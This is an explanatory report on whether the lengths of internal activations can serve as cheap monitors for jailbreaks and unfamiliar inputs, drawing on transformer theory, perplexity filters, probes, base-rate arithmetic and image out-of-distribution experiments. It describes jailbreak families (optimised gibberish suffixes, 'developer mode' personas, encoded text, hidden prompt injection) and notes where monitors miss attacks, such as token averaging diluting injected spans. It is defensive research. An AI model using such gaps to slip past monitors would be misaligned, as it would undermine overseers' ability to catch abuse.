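# Can the norms of internal activations flag jailbreaks and anomalous inputs to language models?

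## Activations, norms and what a monitor has to detect

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and revises it layer by layer. Researchers call the vector for one token at one layer an activation, or hidden state. The norm of an activation is the vector's magnitude.

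Companies train their chat models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with weapons or with breaking into computers. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get the answer anyway. A program that used activation norms to flag jailbreaks would need very little extra computation, because the model already produces the activations. It might also flag harmless inputs that are unlike anything in the training data. Most of the evidence on whether this could work comes from image classifiers, word vectors and ordinary text. Few researchers have measured norms on jailbreak prompts directly.

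### One token's path through a model

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the dimensions needed to follow a token through a real model. The larger model has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. It looks up each input token in a table called the embedding, which returns a vector of 2,880 numbers. This vector starts the token's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. This description comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) and fits almost any transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

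The model has 36 layers with two blocks each. The attention block combines information from this token and from earlier ones. The second block, a "mixture of experts", works on the one token alone and runs 4 of its 128 small networks. Each block outputs 2,880 numbers, and the model adds them to the stream. After the last layer the activation is therefore a plain sum of 73 vectors, the embedding e plus 36 attention outputs a and 36 expert outputs m:

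h = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₃₆ + m₃₆)

Sums of this kind tend to get longer as terms are added, and *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) gives this as the reason for the normalisation layers in these models. A normalisation layer rescales a vector to a standard size before the next computation uses it. In gpt-oss, the layer before each block divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so the block receives the same input whether the original vector was long or short. The stream itself keeps its length, so the length has to be measured there. After the last block, the model normalises once more and multiplies by a final matrix, the unembedding. This gives one score for each of the 201,088 tokens, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

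Not all models use a single stream. DeepSeek (2026) built its V4 models with several parallel streams per token, which the layers mix. In such a model, "the norm" of a token is ambiguous unless we specify a particular stream or all of them together.

A vector with three entries, rather than 2,880, is enough to show the difference between norm and direction. The norm of (2, 3, 6) is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7. Dividing the vector by 7 gives its direction, (0.29, 0.43, 0.86), which has norm 1. The vector (4, 6, 12) has the same direction and twice the norm, while (6, 2, 3) has norm 7 but a different direction. A monitor that uses only norms gives (2, 3, 6) and (6, 2, 3) the same score, no matter how much they differ in what they represent in the model.

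Taking norms discards a lot of information. A 1,000-token prompt produces 36,000 activations in gpt-oss-120b, one per token and layer, or about 104 million numbers. Replacing each activation with its norm leaves 36,000 numbers, and the designer of a monitor still has to choose layers and average over tokens to get a single number.

### Four properties that come apart

Here, a monitor is any rule that scores an input and flags it when the score crosses a threshold. People often want a monitor to detect that "something is off" about a prompt, which can refer to any of at least four properties.

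The model may be unsure, meaning that it spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The input may be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it is unlike the data the model was trained on. The content may be harmful. The wording may be chosen to manipulate the model into not refusing. The entries below are typical expectations for a capable model, and in them each property appears without at least one of the others.

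| Input | Model unsure | Input unfamiliar | Content harmful | Wording manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The winning lottery number was" | yes | no | no | no |
| A soup recipe in a rare language | perhaps | yes | no | no |
| A plain question about making a nerve agent | no | no | yes | no |
| A harmless task inside a high-pressure role-play | no | no | no | yes |
| A fluent role-play jailbreak | no | no | yes | yes |

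It is well documented that an image classifier's uncertainty doesn't always match how unfamiliar an image is. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. The classifiers were much less certain about ImageNet photographs that show several objects at once than about others. Their uncertainty about images of striped textures, which belong to none of the thousand categories, looked just like their uncertainty about ordinary photographs.

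Harm and manipulation can also vary independently, and dataset builders make use of this. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced the WildJailbreak dataset, which contains harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and adversarial wording. Language models produced the harmless adversarial prompts by rewriting innocent requests using tactics from real users' jailbreaks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) has a similar set of harmless role-play prompts. The sample prompt reads like a jailbreak but counts as benign. It addresses the model as a college admissions officer under immense pressure, who must report on the racial diversity of applicants or face severe consequences for "you and your family".

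A typical jailbreak combines harmful content with manipulative wording. A score that tracks only unfamiliarity will catch a jailbreak only if it is also unfamiliar, and will flag the soup recipe as well. The usefulness of norms therefore depends on which of the four properties, if any, the activation norm tracks, and on how many jailbreaks have that property.

### What jailbreaks look like

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by how they work. A jailbreak's appearance matters more for monitoring, and a coarser division is enough.

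Some attacks add a suffix, usually gibberish, to the end of a readable request. An automated search finds the suffix by trying strings of tokens and keeping those that make the model less likely to refuse. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tests a version that runs 500 rounds of search to produce a 20-token suffix.

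Role-play and persona prompts are fluent and often long. They tell the model that it is a character without morals, or that it now runs in a "developer mode" with no restrictions. Others present the request as part of a novel or a research project, or appeal to urgency and authority. None of these prompts can be identified by their spelling or grammar.

Encoded text hides a request through changes such as missing vowels, dots between letters and look-alike characters. Giarrusso and colleagues describe such requests as out-of-distribution, meaning far from the examples in a model's safety training. The prompts can still be quite familiar from the much larger body of text on which the model first learned to predict tokens, because misspelt and oddly punctuated text is common on the internet.

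Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page, a file or the output of a software tool, which the model then reads while working for an innocent user. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a survey of attacks on language models, classes this as prompt injection, separate from jailbreaking, and found 472 mentions of it in 192 papers, compared with 2,869 mentions of jailbreaking in 712. Hidden instructions are hard for any monitor that averages over tokens to detect. If 20 tokens out of 2,000 have unusual activations, they make up only one per cent of the tokens being averaged.

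An attack can also be spread over several messages in a conversation, each of which can look harmless on its own. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students attack an Italian-English model and collected 1,364 conversations, with an average of about three adversarial prompts each.

### Three monitors

The simplest norm score for a prompt of n tokens picks one layer and averages the lengths of the activations there:

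norm score = (‖h₁‖ + ‖h₂‖ + … + ‖hₙ‖) / n

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, computed these per-token norms at every layer of several models. They averaged over prompts rather than over tokens to compare jailbreaks and benign prompts as groups. Their jailbreaks were mostly persona and role-play prompts and included no optimised suffixes.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it:

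perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

If the model gives every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. A perplexity filter flags prompts whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. Jain and colleagues also tried a version that checks the text in windows, ten tokens long in their main test, so that the filter can catch a short stretch of gibberish in an otherwise fluent prompt. They tested the filter on optimised suffixes, which Kadali and Papalexakis's data does not include, so results from the two papers do not show which signal is better.

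A linear probe is a small classifier trained on activations. It has a weight vector w with as many entries as the activation, and it multiplies the two entry by entry, adds up the products, and averages over tokens:

probe score = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ) / n

The score is high when activations point in the same direction as w. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give this formula as their simplest baseline in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their work on more elaborate probes informed the ones Google now runs on its Gemini models. The score also depends on an activation's length, since doubling the activation doubles w·h. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) remove most of that effect by normalising the activations before their probe uses them.

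To train a probe, someone has to collect and label harmful examples, and the probe may do badly on attacks unlike them. A norm score or a perplexity filter needs only some ordinary prompts to set a threshold.

### Error rates and base rates

Each of these monitors outputs a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which an input is flagged. The usual method is to pick an acceptable rate of false alarms, say 5%, run the monitor on a sample of benign prompts, and set the threshold so that 95% of them score below it. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the monitor flags, and the true positive rate is the share of attacks that it catches.

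Papers often summarise a monitor's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at a particular threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK, a monitor that compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts. On one family of suffix attacks against Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught 11.4% of the attacks when the threshold was set for 5% false alarms. The attack scores were tightly clustered just below that threshold, so detection rose to 100% when the actual false-alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

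A monitor may also exceed its intended false-positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for a 5% rate on a curated set of instructions, but on prompts from real users the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model.

False positive rate (FPR) often means something different in studies of OOD images than in jailbreak detection. In OOD studies, the positive class is often the in-distribution one, so a false positive is an OOD image that the system wrongly accepted. Li and colleagues report an average "FPR@95" above 60% for methods based on the classifier's uncertainty, which means that a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images also accepts more than 60% of OOD images. In jailbreak detection, where attacks are the positive class, the same result would be reported as an FPR of 5% and a detection rate below 40%.

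When attacks are rare, most of the alarms from even a good monitor can be false. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its monitor catches 90% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags 900 attacks, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 benign prompts. Only about 8% of the 10,890 flagged prompts are attacks.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. In the form that *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses, the odds that a flag is right equal the true positive rate divided by the FPR, times the odds of an attack before any flag. Here that is 90 × 1/999, or roughly 1 to 11. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through these ratios for deepfake detection and shows what changes them. If attacks make up 1% of traffic instead of 0.1%, 47.6% of flags are right. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% at the original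 attack rate gives 47.4%. A monitor's AUROC does not change with the share of attacks, so it does not show what share of flags are right. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports detection at false positive rates as low as 0.1% for this reason. The lowest FPR that MTK reached on real users' prompts with its curated threshold was 11.6%, which would produce about 116,000 false alarms alongside the same 900 true ones.

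How much a false alarm matters depends on how the system responds to a flag. Refusing 9,990 innocent people is poor service, but a flag can instead trigger a closer check. Kramár and colleagues used a probe that needs little compute to classify the clear cases, and passed only the doubtful ones, about 8% in one set-up, to a large language model. A norm score could do the same first screening without being very accurate. In the example, the second check, which needs more compute, would cover 10,890 prompts instead of a million, though the 100 attacks that the first monitor missed would not be sent to it.

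## Why length might carry information: the theory

A norm score can only work if activations are longer for some inputs than for others. Researchers have proposed two reasons to expect this, mainly from work on image models. Length may reflect the model's confidence, or it may reflect how often training covered similar inputs. One reason to doubt that this applies to language models is that their normalisation layers remove an activation's length before the next computation uses it.

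### Length as confidence

An image classifier first turns the image into a feature vector z, its last activation. It then multiplies z by a weight matrix W to get one score, or logit, for each class, and usually adds a small constant to each score. Finally, the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose three classes have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If we double the length of the feature vector and keep its direction, the scores become 4, 2 and 0 (ignoring the constants) and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The classifier makes the same prediction with more confidence. Wei, Xie and colleagues proved in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) that multiplying all the scores by a number above 1 never changes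 the predicted class and never lowers its probability.

Developers usually train classifiers to minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If the first class is right, doubling the vector cuts this loss from 0.41 to 0.14. If the third class is right, the loss rises from 2.41 to 4.14. For a small relative change in length, the change in loss is proportional to

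Σ pᵢfᵢ − f_y

where f are the scores, p the probabilities and y the right class. In words, this is the probability-weighted average score minus the score of the right class. In the example it is 1.58 − 2 = −0.42, so making the vector 1% longer lowers the loss by about 0.004. The expression is negative for any correct prediction, and it shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes more certain but never gets there. Training therefore keeps lengthening the features of examples that the classifier already gets right, even when there is no accuracy left to gain.

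So far the argument covers only training examples. To conclude that an unfamiliar input will have a short vector, we need a reason why the lengthening doesn't carry over to it. *A Non-isotropic Probabilistic Take on Proxy-based Deep Metric Learning* (Kirchhof, Roth and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason drawn from earlier work. A feature vector is roughly a sum of contributions from the cues in an image. If many cues belong to the same class, their contributions point the same way and add up to a long vector. A bird half hidden by branches provides fewer cues, so its vector is shorter. The paper's method uses this idea by treating a vector's direction as the content of the image and its norm as the certainty.

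I think the story about cues is plausible, but it is not a proof.

 

Wei and colleagues tracked the length of the score vector while training a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. The length grew for those photographs, but also for pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the categories. A detector based on length works only if the length grows more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. The softmax argument alone does not guarantee this, so it has to be tested on trained classifiers.

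An activation's length can also change without changing the length of the scores. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found the two lengths nearly proportional in several image classifiers. But one of their networks has 512 features and only ten classes, so a feature vector can grow in at least 502 dimensions without changing any score. The confidence argument gives no reason to expect length in those dimensions to carry information.

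### Length as a record of training

SimCLR and SimSiam are two well-known methods for training image models without labels. Both take two altered copies of a photograph and train a network to give them output vectors, called embeddings, that point the same way. SimCLR also pushes the embeddings of different photographs apart. Both methods compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors and not on their norms, or lengths. In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) argue that training still affects the norms.

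Suppose training turns an embedding z towards a target, and the loss depends only on the angle φ between them. Stretching z along its own direction does not change the angle or the loss, so the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss changes fastest, is perpendicular to z. A sideways nudge of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one, so the gradient's size, sin φ / ‖z‖, is inversely proportional to the norm.

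One step of gradient descent with learning rate γ adds a perpendicular vector of length γ sin φ / ‖z‖. The old embedding and the step are the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the new embedding is the long side. By Pythagoras,

‖z′‖² = ‖z‖² + γ² sin²φ / ‖z‖²

The last term is never negative, so a step can lengthen the embedding but not shorten it. With γ = 1 and sin φ = 0.8, an embedding of length 2 takes a step of 0.4, turns by 11 degrees and grows to 2.04. An embedding of length 8 takes a step of 0.1, turns by 0.7 degrees and barely grows. The second embedding is four times as long and turns about a sixteenth as far, which is why long embeddings change direction slowly during training.

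If each step lengthens the vector, the features that come up most often in training should end up longest. But length grows much more slowly than the number of steps. With a constant angle, the formula implies that the fourth power of the length grows in proportion to the number of steps, so doubling the length takes about 16 times as many steps. *Heated-Up Softmax Embedding* (2018) had already noted that perpendicular steps cannot change the norm much.

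Draganov and colleagues first checked the idea in a simulation with four artificial classes and a two-layer network. Embeddings in crowded regions had larger norms. When one class supplied about half of the examples, the next a quarter, and so on, embeddings from the common classes grew longer than those from the rare ones.

They then trained SimCLR and SimSiam on CIFAR-10 for 512 passes through the data and compared norms across datasets. Norms were slightly lower on unseen CIFAR-10 photographs than on the training set, and much lower on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred different categories. The same pattern appeared when they swapped the two datasets.

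The researchers also sorted images into bins by embedding norm and classified each image by the labels of its nearest neighbours. Accuracy rose steadily from the bins with short embeddings to those with long ones, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-category subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 test images, each labelled by about 50 people, disagreement among the labellers fell as the norm rose.

These results fit the prediction well, but they don't show that the Pythagoras argument is the cause. The derivation assumes that training can move z independently of other embeddings. That is true of a row in a language model's embedding table, and *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (2026) derives the same growth for token embeddings that a model normalises before use. But a network computes a photograph's embedding from weights that all photographs share, so training can't move that embedding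 independently. Most training also includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With suitable weight decay, the norms in Draganov and colleagues' experiments fell during training, and in SimSiam they could fall even without it. Embeddings therefore did not always grow, although familiar images had longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones. Draganov and colleagues leave open how to bound an input's unfamiliarity from its norm.

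The typical norm also depends on choices unrelated to the data. Dividing all the initial weights by a constant made embeddings shorter from the start and sped up learning. After 500 passes, SimSiam's accuracy on the ImageNet subset was 67.2% with this change and 62.0% without it. A monitor therefore has to compare each norm with norms from the same model on known inputs.

The theory from Draganov and colleagues also holds only at the output where the loss applies, so they measured norms there. A monitor of a language model might use any layer, including layers the theory doesn't cover.

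### What normalisation removes

RMSNorm, the normalisation layer in gpt-oss and many other language models, computes

RMSNorm(h) = h / √(‖h‖²/d + ε)

where d is the number of entries in h and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Leaving those factors and ε aside, the vector (2, 3, 6) becomes (0.49, 0.74, 1.48), and so does its double, (4, 6, 12). The output always has length √d, as *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) points out, which for the 2,880 entries of gpt-oss-120b is about 53.7. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries first but ignores length in the same way. This is a known property of both designs: *Layer Normalization* (2016) and *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced them, each include it in their analysis.

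In pre-norm transformers such as gpt-oss, the usual design today, the activation h passes through such a normalization layer before every block and before the final matrix. The blocks' outputs and the final scores therefore depend on the direction of h, not its length.

The confidence argument therefore fails at the output of a language model, since doubling the last activation doesn't change the scores. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, confirmed this on Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model. When they multiplied its final activations by factors from 0.1 to 10, the loss hardly changed. When they skipped the final normalisation, the loss depended sharply on the factor.

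Without that final normalisation layer, the argument also applies to language models. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, proved that cross-entropy then pushes the norm up whenever the right token has the highest score. When they trained small transformers on children's stories and gradually removed the final normalisation, the scores grew rapidly unless they added a penalty to hold the scale in place. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, designed a model that stores length and direction separately and multiplies the output scores by the length, so a longer vector gives a sharper prediction by construction.

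In standard models, longer activations can even go with lower confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes neurons in GPT-2 that regulate confidence by adding long vectors that the output matrix almost ignores. The added length makes normalisation shrink the rest of the activation, which lowers the output scores.

The training-record argument holds up better. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the derivative of RMSNorm, which, like the cosine gradient, removes any component along the vector and divides by the vector's length. The gradient of a language model's loss at the last activation is therefore perpendicular to that activation, and smaller when the activation is longer. But the activation is again computed from shared weights, so it need not lengthen with each training step.

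Length can also grow without carrying useful information. Sharma and Vu trained looped models, which run the same stack of layers several times, without normalisation between the loops. A 44-million-parameter model with a normalised output ended with an average norm of 5,674 and a perplexity of 5.40. The same model without output normalisation had a norm of 15 and a slightly lower perplexity of 5.30. In a separate test on looped models with a normalised output, resetting each token's norm to its value after the first loop raised the average loss by only 0.0004 to 0.0005.

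### How far a layer can turn an activation

Length still affects the computation in one way, because the model adds each block's output to the activation itself, not to the normalised copy. Suppose the output has length 5 and is perpendicular to the activation. Adding it turns an activation of length 10 by about 27 degrees, but one of length 100 by less than 3 degrees. The next block reads the new direction, so it receives a very different input in the two cases.

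Figliolia and Millidge point out that the block can't correct for this because it has no access to the token's norm. Training can only tune its output to the typical norm at that layer. Later layers will therefore update an unusually long activation too weakly and an unusually short one too strongly, which is one reason an abnormal norm might matter.

The same effect appears over the depth of a model. The last activation in gpt-oss-120b is a sum of 73 vectors. If these were equally long, their sum would be about 8.5 times as long as each of them when all were perpendicular to one another, and 73 times as long when all pointed the same way. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems and found that the activation grew faster than the blocks' outputs. The outputs dropped sharply relative to the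 activation around the middle of the model and recovered only in the last few layers. A norm score therefore has to compare activations from the same layer, or it will mostly measure depth.

A token may also have a huge norm because of its position, whatever the text is about. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) studied the first token of a text, which later tokens often attend to heavily. During training, error signals from those later tokens flow back to the first one. In the models they examined, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. Normalisation divides gradients by the activation's length, so a very long activation damps this signal, and Chen and colleagues argue that models learn long first-token activations for that reason. When they weakened the gradients by other means, the extreme activations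 shrank.

Activation norms may vary little within a layer, which would limit what a norm score can detect. The length of a vector with many independent random entries is nearly constant. With 2,880 entries from a standard normal distribution, it is about 53.7, give or take 0.7. Real activations are not independent random numbers, but *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports that their norms also fall in a narrow range in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, so prompts differ mainly in direction. A norm score could still work, because a 3% shift is easy to detect if benign prompts vary by 1%. But any signal is likely to be small compared with the differences in direction, which the score ignores.

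### Predictions for a language model

If length reflects confidence, activations should be long where the next token is obvious and short where many tokens are possible. Activations would then be short over most of an adversarial suffix, because its tokens are hard to predict. At the end of the prompt the activations may instead be long, because the search has selected a suffix after which the model is likely to start answering. An average over the prompt would mix the short and long activations. However, given the final normalisation, there is no strong reason to expect this pattern in a standard model.

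If length reflects what the model saw in training, common kinds of text should have longer activations than rare ones. Gibberish and the soup recipe in a rare language should both have low norms, while a fluent role-play prompt should have a normal one, because training data is full of fiction and dialogue. A monitor built on this idea would flag low norms. The normalisation argument gives no basis for predicting which inputs have long activations. It implies only that any difference in norm affects the model by changing how strongly later blocks can turn the activation.

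None of these arguments depends on whether an input is harmful. Cross-entropy depends on how predictable the next token is, and the cosine gradient depends on angles and on how often similar examples come up. A plain question about making a nerve agent may be easy to predict and may resemble many chemistry questions in the training data. Training a model to refuse doesn't change this. A model can assign nearly all its probability to starting its reply with a refusal, and after a successful jailbreak it can assign just as much to starting with an answer. Under the confidence argument, activations should be long in both cases.

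If jailbreaks have unusual norms, the theory suggests that the cause is something incidental to them, such as rare wording, an odd format or token position. Benign prompts with the same features should then have unusual norms too.

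## Experiments on image models

Image classifiers allow a fairly direct test of the theory, because the researcher decides which inputs count as unfamiliar. In the usual experiment, researchers take a classifier trained on one collection of photographs and show it new photographs of the same kind, mixed with images from elsewhere. The usual measure is the FPR95, or miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts as familiar when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. A detector that guessed at random would have a miss rate of 95%.

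### Short vectors for unfamiliar images

By 2018 researchers had noticed that classifiers tend to produce longer feature vectors for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Others used this difference to reject strangers' faces and to rate the quality of face photographs. One explanation, based on the softmax argument in the previous section, is that training lengthens features. But when Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) trained a network with weight decay in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, its features became shorter overall, yet familiar images still had longer vectors than unfamiliar ones.

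Their own explanation is that the norm equals the confidence of a classifier hidden inside the layer. It applies to networks of fully connected layers whose neurons output zero instead of a negative number (ReLU networks). For any one image, the rest of the network after a given layer is equivalent to multiplying that layer's activation a by a matrix C with one row per class. The hidden classifier replaces each positive entry of C with +1 and every other entry with −1, then multiplies the resulting matrix by a.

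Suppose the activation is a = (2, 0, 3, 1), and the hidden classifier's row for the right class has the signs (+1, −1, +1, +1). The score for that class is 2 + 0 + 3 + 1 = 6, which equals the L1 norm of a, the sum of its absolute entries. No other set of signs gives a higher score, so if training has aligned the signs with the activation, the L1 norm is the hidden classifier's top score. If the last sign were −1, the score would be 4, which is 2 less than the norm. Park and colleagues proved that this gap is at most the largest entry of a times the total difference between the two sign patterns, which here is 3 × 2 = 6. When they trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10, the gap shrank and the hidden classifiers became more accurate.

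This ties a vector's length to the hidden classifier's confidence, so unfamiliar images have short vectors only if the classifier is unsure about them. Park and colleagues assume that it is, based on earlier theory that holds under certain conditions. An unfamiliar image that produces a confident wrong answer will also have a long vector.

The effect doesn't need meaningful classes. Park and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of label. With random labels, the norm separated unfamiliar images from the training photographs but not from new photographs of the same kind, because the network had memorised particular pictures. When images with the same label resembled each other, the norm also separated unfamiliar images from new photographs. When every image had the same label, the network had nothing to tell apart, and training did not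 improve detection.

Park and colleagues also argue that the ordinary norm misses half of the evidence. A familiar image switches some neurons on and others off, but a neuron that is off adds nothing to the norm. Their negative-aware norm therefore divides by the number of active neurons:

NAN(a) = ‖a‖₁ / (number of non-zero entries in a)

The vectors (6, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 2, 1) both have an L1 norm of 6, but their negative-aware norms are 6 and 1.5.

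On ImageNet, with the larger ResNet-50, this score had an average miss rate of 31.6% over four collections of plants, scenes and textures, compared with 37.0% for the best of eight other detectors. When Park and colleagues removed the division and used the L1 norm alone, the miss rate rose to 95.2% and the AUROC fell from 0.923 to 0.580, barely better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised the miss rate only from 30.1% to 43.0%. Although the paper makes the best-known theoretical case for the feature norm, nearly all the useful information in its ImageNet experiment was in the number of active neurons.

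### The choice of layer

Park and colleagues measured norms in the last hidden layer. In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) found that this can be the wrong place to measure them. In their networks trained on CIFAR-10, pictures of house numbers produced low norms in every block (a group of layers) except the last, where they activated the network strongly. Images with a lot of fine detail had higher norms than familiar photographs in the early blocks, which respond to edges, and lower norms only in later blocks.

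Their method picks a block without needing any unfamiliar images:

1. Cut each training image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the nine tiles. This destroys the objects in the picture, so the result can stand in for an unfamiliar image.
2. Compute the FeatureNorm of both versions at every block. A block outputs many channels, each of them a small grid of numbers. Set the negative numbers to zero, take the L2 norm of each channel, and average over the channels.
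3. Divide the original's FeatureNorm by the shuffled version's, and average over the training images. This gives the block's NormRatio.
4. Choose the block with the highest NormRatio, and flag new images whose FeatureNorm there falls below the threshold.

The method selected the second-to-last block in ResNet-18 and the last block in VGG16, an older convolutional network. With VGG16 on ImageNet, it missed 27.6% of unfamiliar images, compared with 53.5% for the best of five competing methods. With a wide variant of ResNet on CIFAR-10, it missed 13.5%, compared with 28.7% for the best competing method. With ResNet-50, it missed 35.5%, more than the 31.4% missed by a competing method.

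These averages hide large differences between test sets. The ResNet-18 detector missed 7% of house numbers but 63% of the scenes in Places365, where using the classifier's top probability did slightly better. Yu and colleagues attribute this to visual complexity, since house numbers are much simpler pictures than CIFAR-10 photographs, while the Places365 scenes are about as complex. The score therefore partly measures how much detail a picture contains.

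The position of the normalisation layer also affected the miss rate. Each block in ResNet-18 applies batch normalisation after the convolution, rescaling activations with averages from the training data. When Yu and colleagues moved this step to the start of the block, the average miss rate fell from 25.7% to 21.0%, and the rate on Places365 fell from 62.5% to 49.3%.

### Training a network to have informative norms

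Another option is to change the training. *T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2023) divides each feature vector by its norm during training and multiplies it by 10, so the final layer always receives a vector of length 10. The method keeps this step when classifying an image but skips the division when testing whether the image is unfamiliar, so the original length can affect the score.

They compared this with ordinary training and with the method of Wei and colleagues, which normalises the class scores instead of the features. The average feature norms for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

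| Training | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.13 |
| Normalised class scores | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.83 |
| Normalised features (T2FNorm) | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.01 |

With the top class probability as the score, T2FNorm lowered the miss rate from 53.4% under ordinary training to 19.7%, while classification accuracy stayed at about 95%. When Regmi and colleagues also normalised the features during scoring, the miss rate rose to 48.7%, so most of the gain depended on the length of the feature vectors. On CIFAR-100 the miss rate fell less, from 78.9% to 68.2%, and they did not test larger images.

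Norms become more informative when features are normalised in training, even though the loss then ignores the norms. Ordinary training gives the network an incentive to make features longer, which can lengthen those of unfamiliar images too. Normalisation removes this incentive. Regmi and colleagues hypothesise that the remaining length depends on whether the image contains patterns that the network learned to recognise. Haas (2023), in *Simple High Quality OoD Detection with L2 Normalization*, likewise reports for a very similar method that the norm is a good proxy for uncertainty after training with normalised features, and a much poorer one after training without them.

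### Peaks and spread inside a channel

Some newer detectors still use the size of activations, but in a different way. Most image networks end by averaging each channel over the whole picture, so a channel with the values 0, 0, 0 and 8 gets the same average as one with four 2s. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) keeps some of the information that averaging loses. One version of the method uses each channel's maximum, and the other adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. With a multiplier of 2, the second version gives the first channel about 8.9 and the second channel 2. An existing detector then scores the resulting vector.

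On Swin-B, an image transformer trained on ImageNet, a detector based on the nearest training examples missed 69.1% of unfamiliar images. Adding the standard deviation cut this to 37.2%, compared with 49.6% for the best earlier method. On ResNet-50, where the best earlier detector missed only 24.8%, the improvement was two percentage points. The maximum was less reliable, helping slightly on Swin-B but raising the nearest-neighbour detector's miss rate from 67.2% to 80.7% on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network.

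These detectors use the whole vector, including its direction. Hassan and colleagues' results therefore show that peaks and spread carry information about familiarity, but not that a norm alone would be enough.

### When the norm hides unfamiliar images

The strongest evidence against the norm comes from Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, who tested 44 publicly available ImageNet models. They studied a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector z is from the average of a class, relative to how much features normally vary in each direction:

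d(z, c) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the mean of class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix describing the spread of features around their class means. The detector flags an image if even the nearest class is far away. Because all classes share one Σ, the method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian (bell-curve) cloud of the same shape.

In about a thousand dimensions, vectors from such a cloud would all have nearly the same norm. Müller and Hein found that the norms in SwinV2-B, a newer version of Swin, instead varied a lot both between and within classes and had heavy tails, meaning many more extreme values than a Gaussian would give. This model classifies 87.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, yet the detector missed 58.2% of the unfamiliar images in NINCO, a test set whose makers had removed images of ImageNet objects. The detector missed 31.3% with a plain vision transformer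 (ViT) that had 84.5% accuracy and norms that roughly matched the Gaussian model's predictions.

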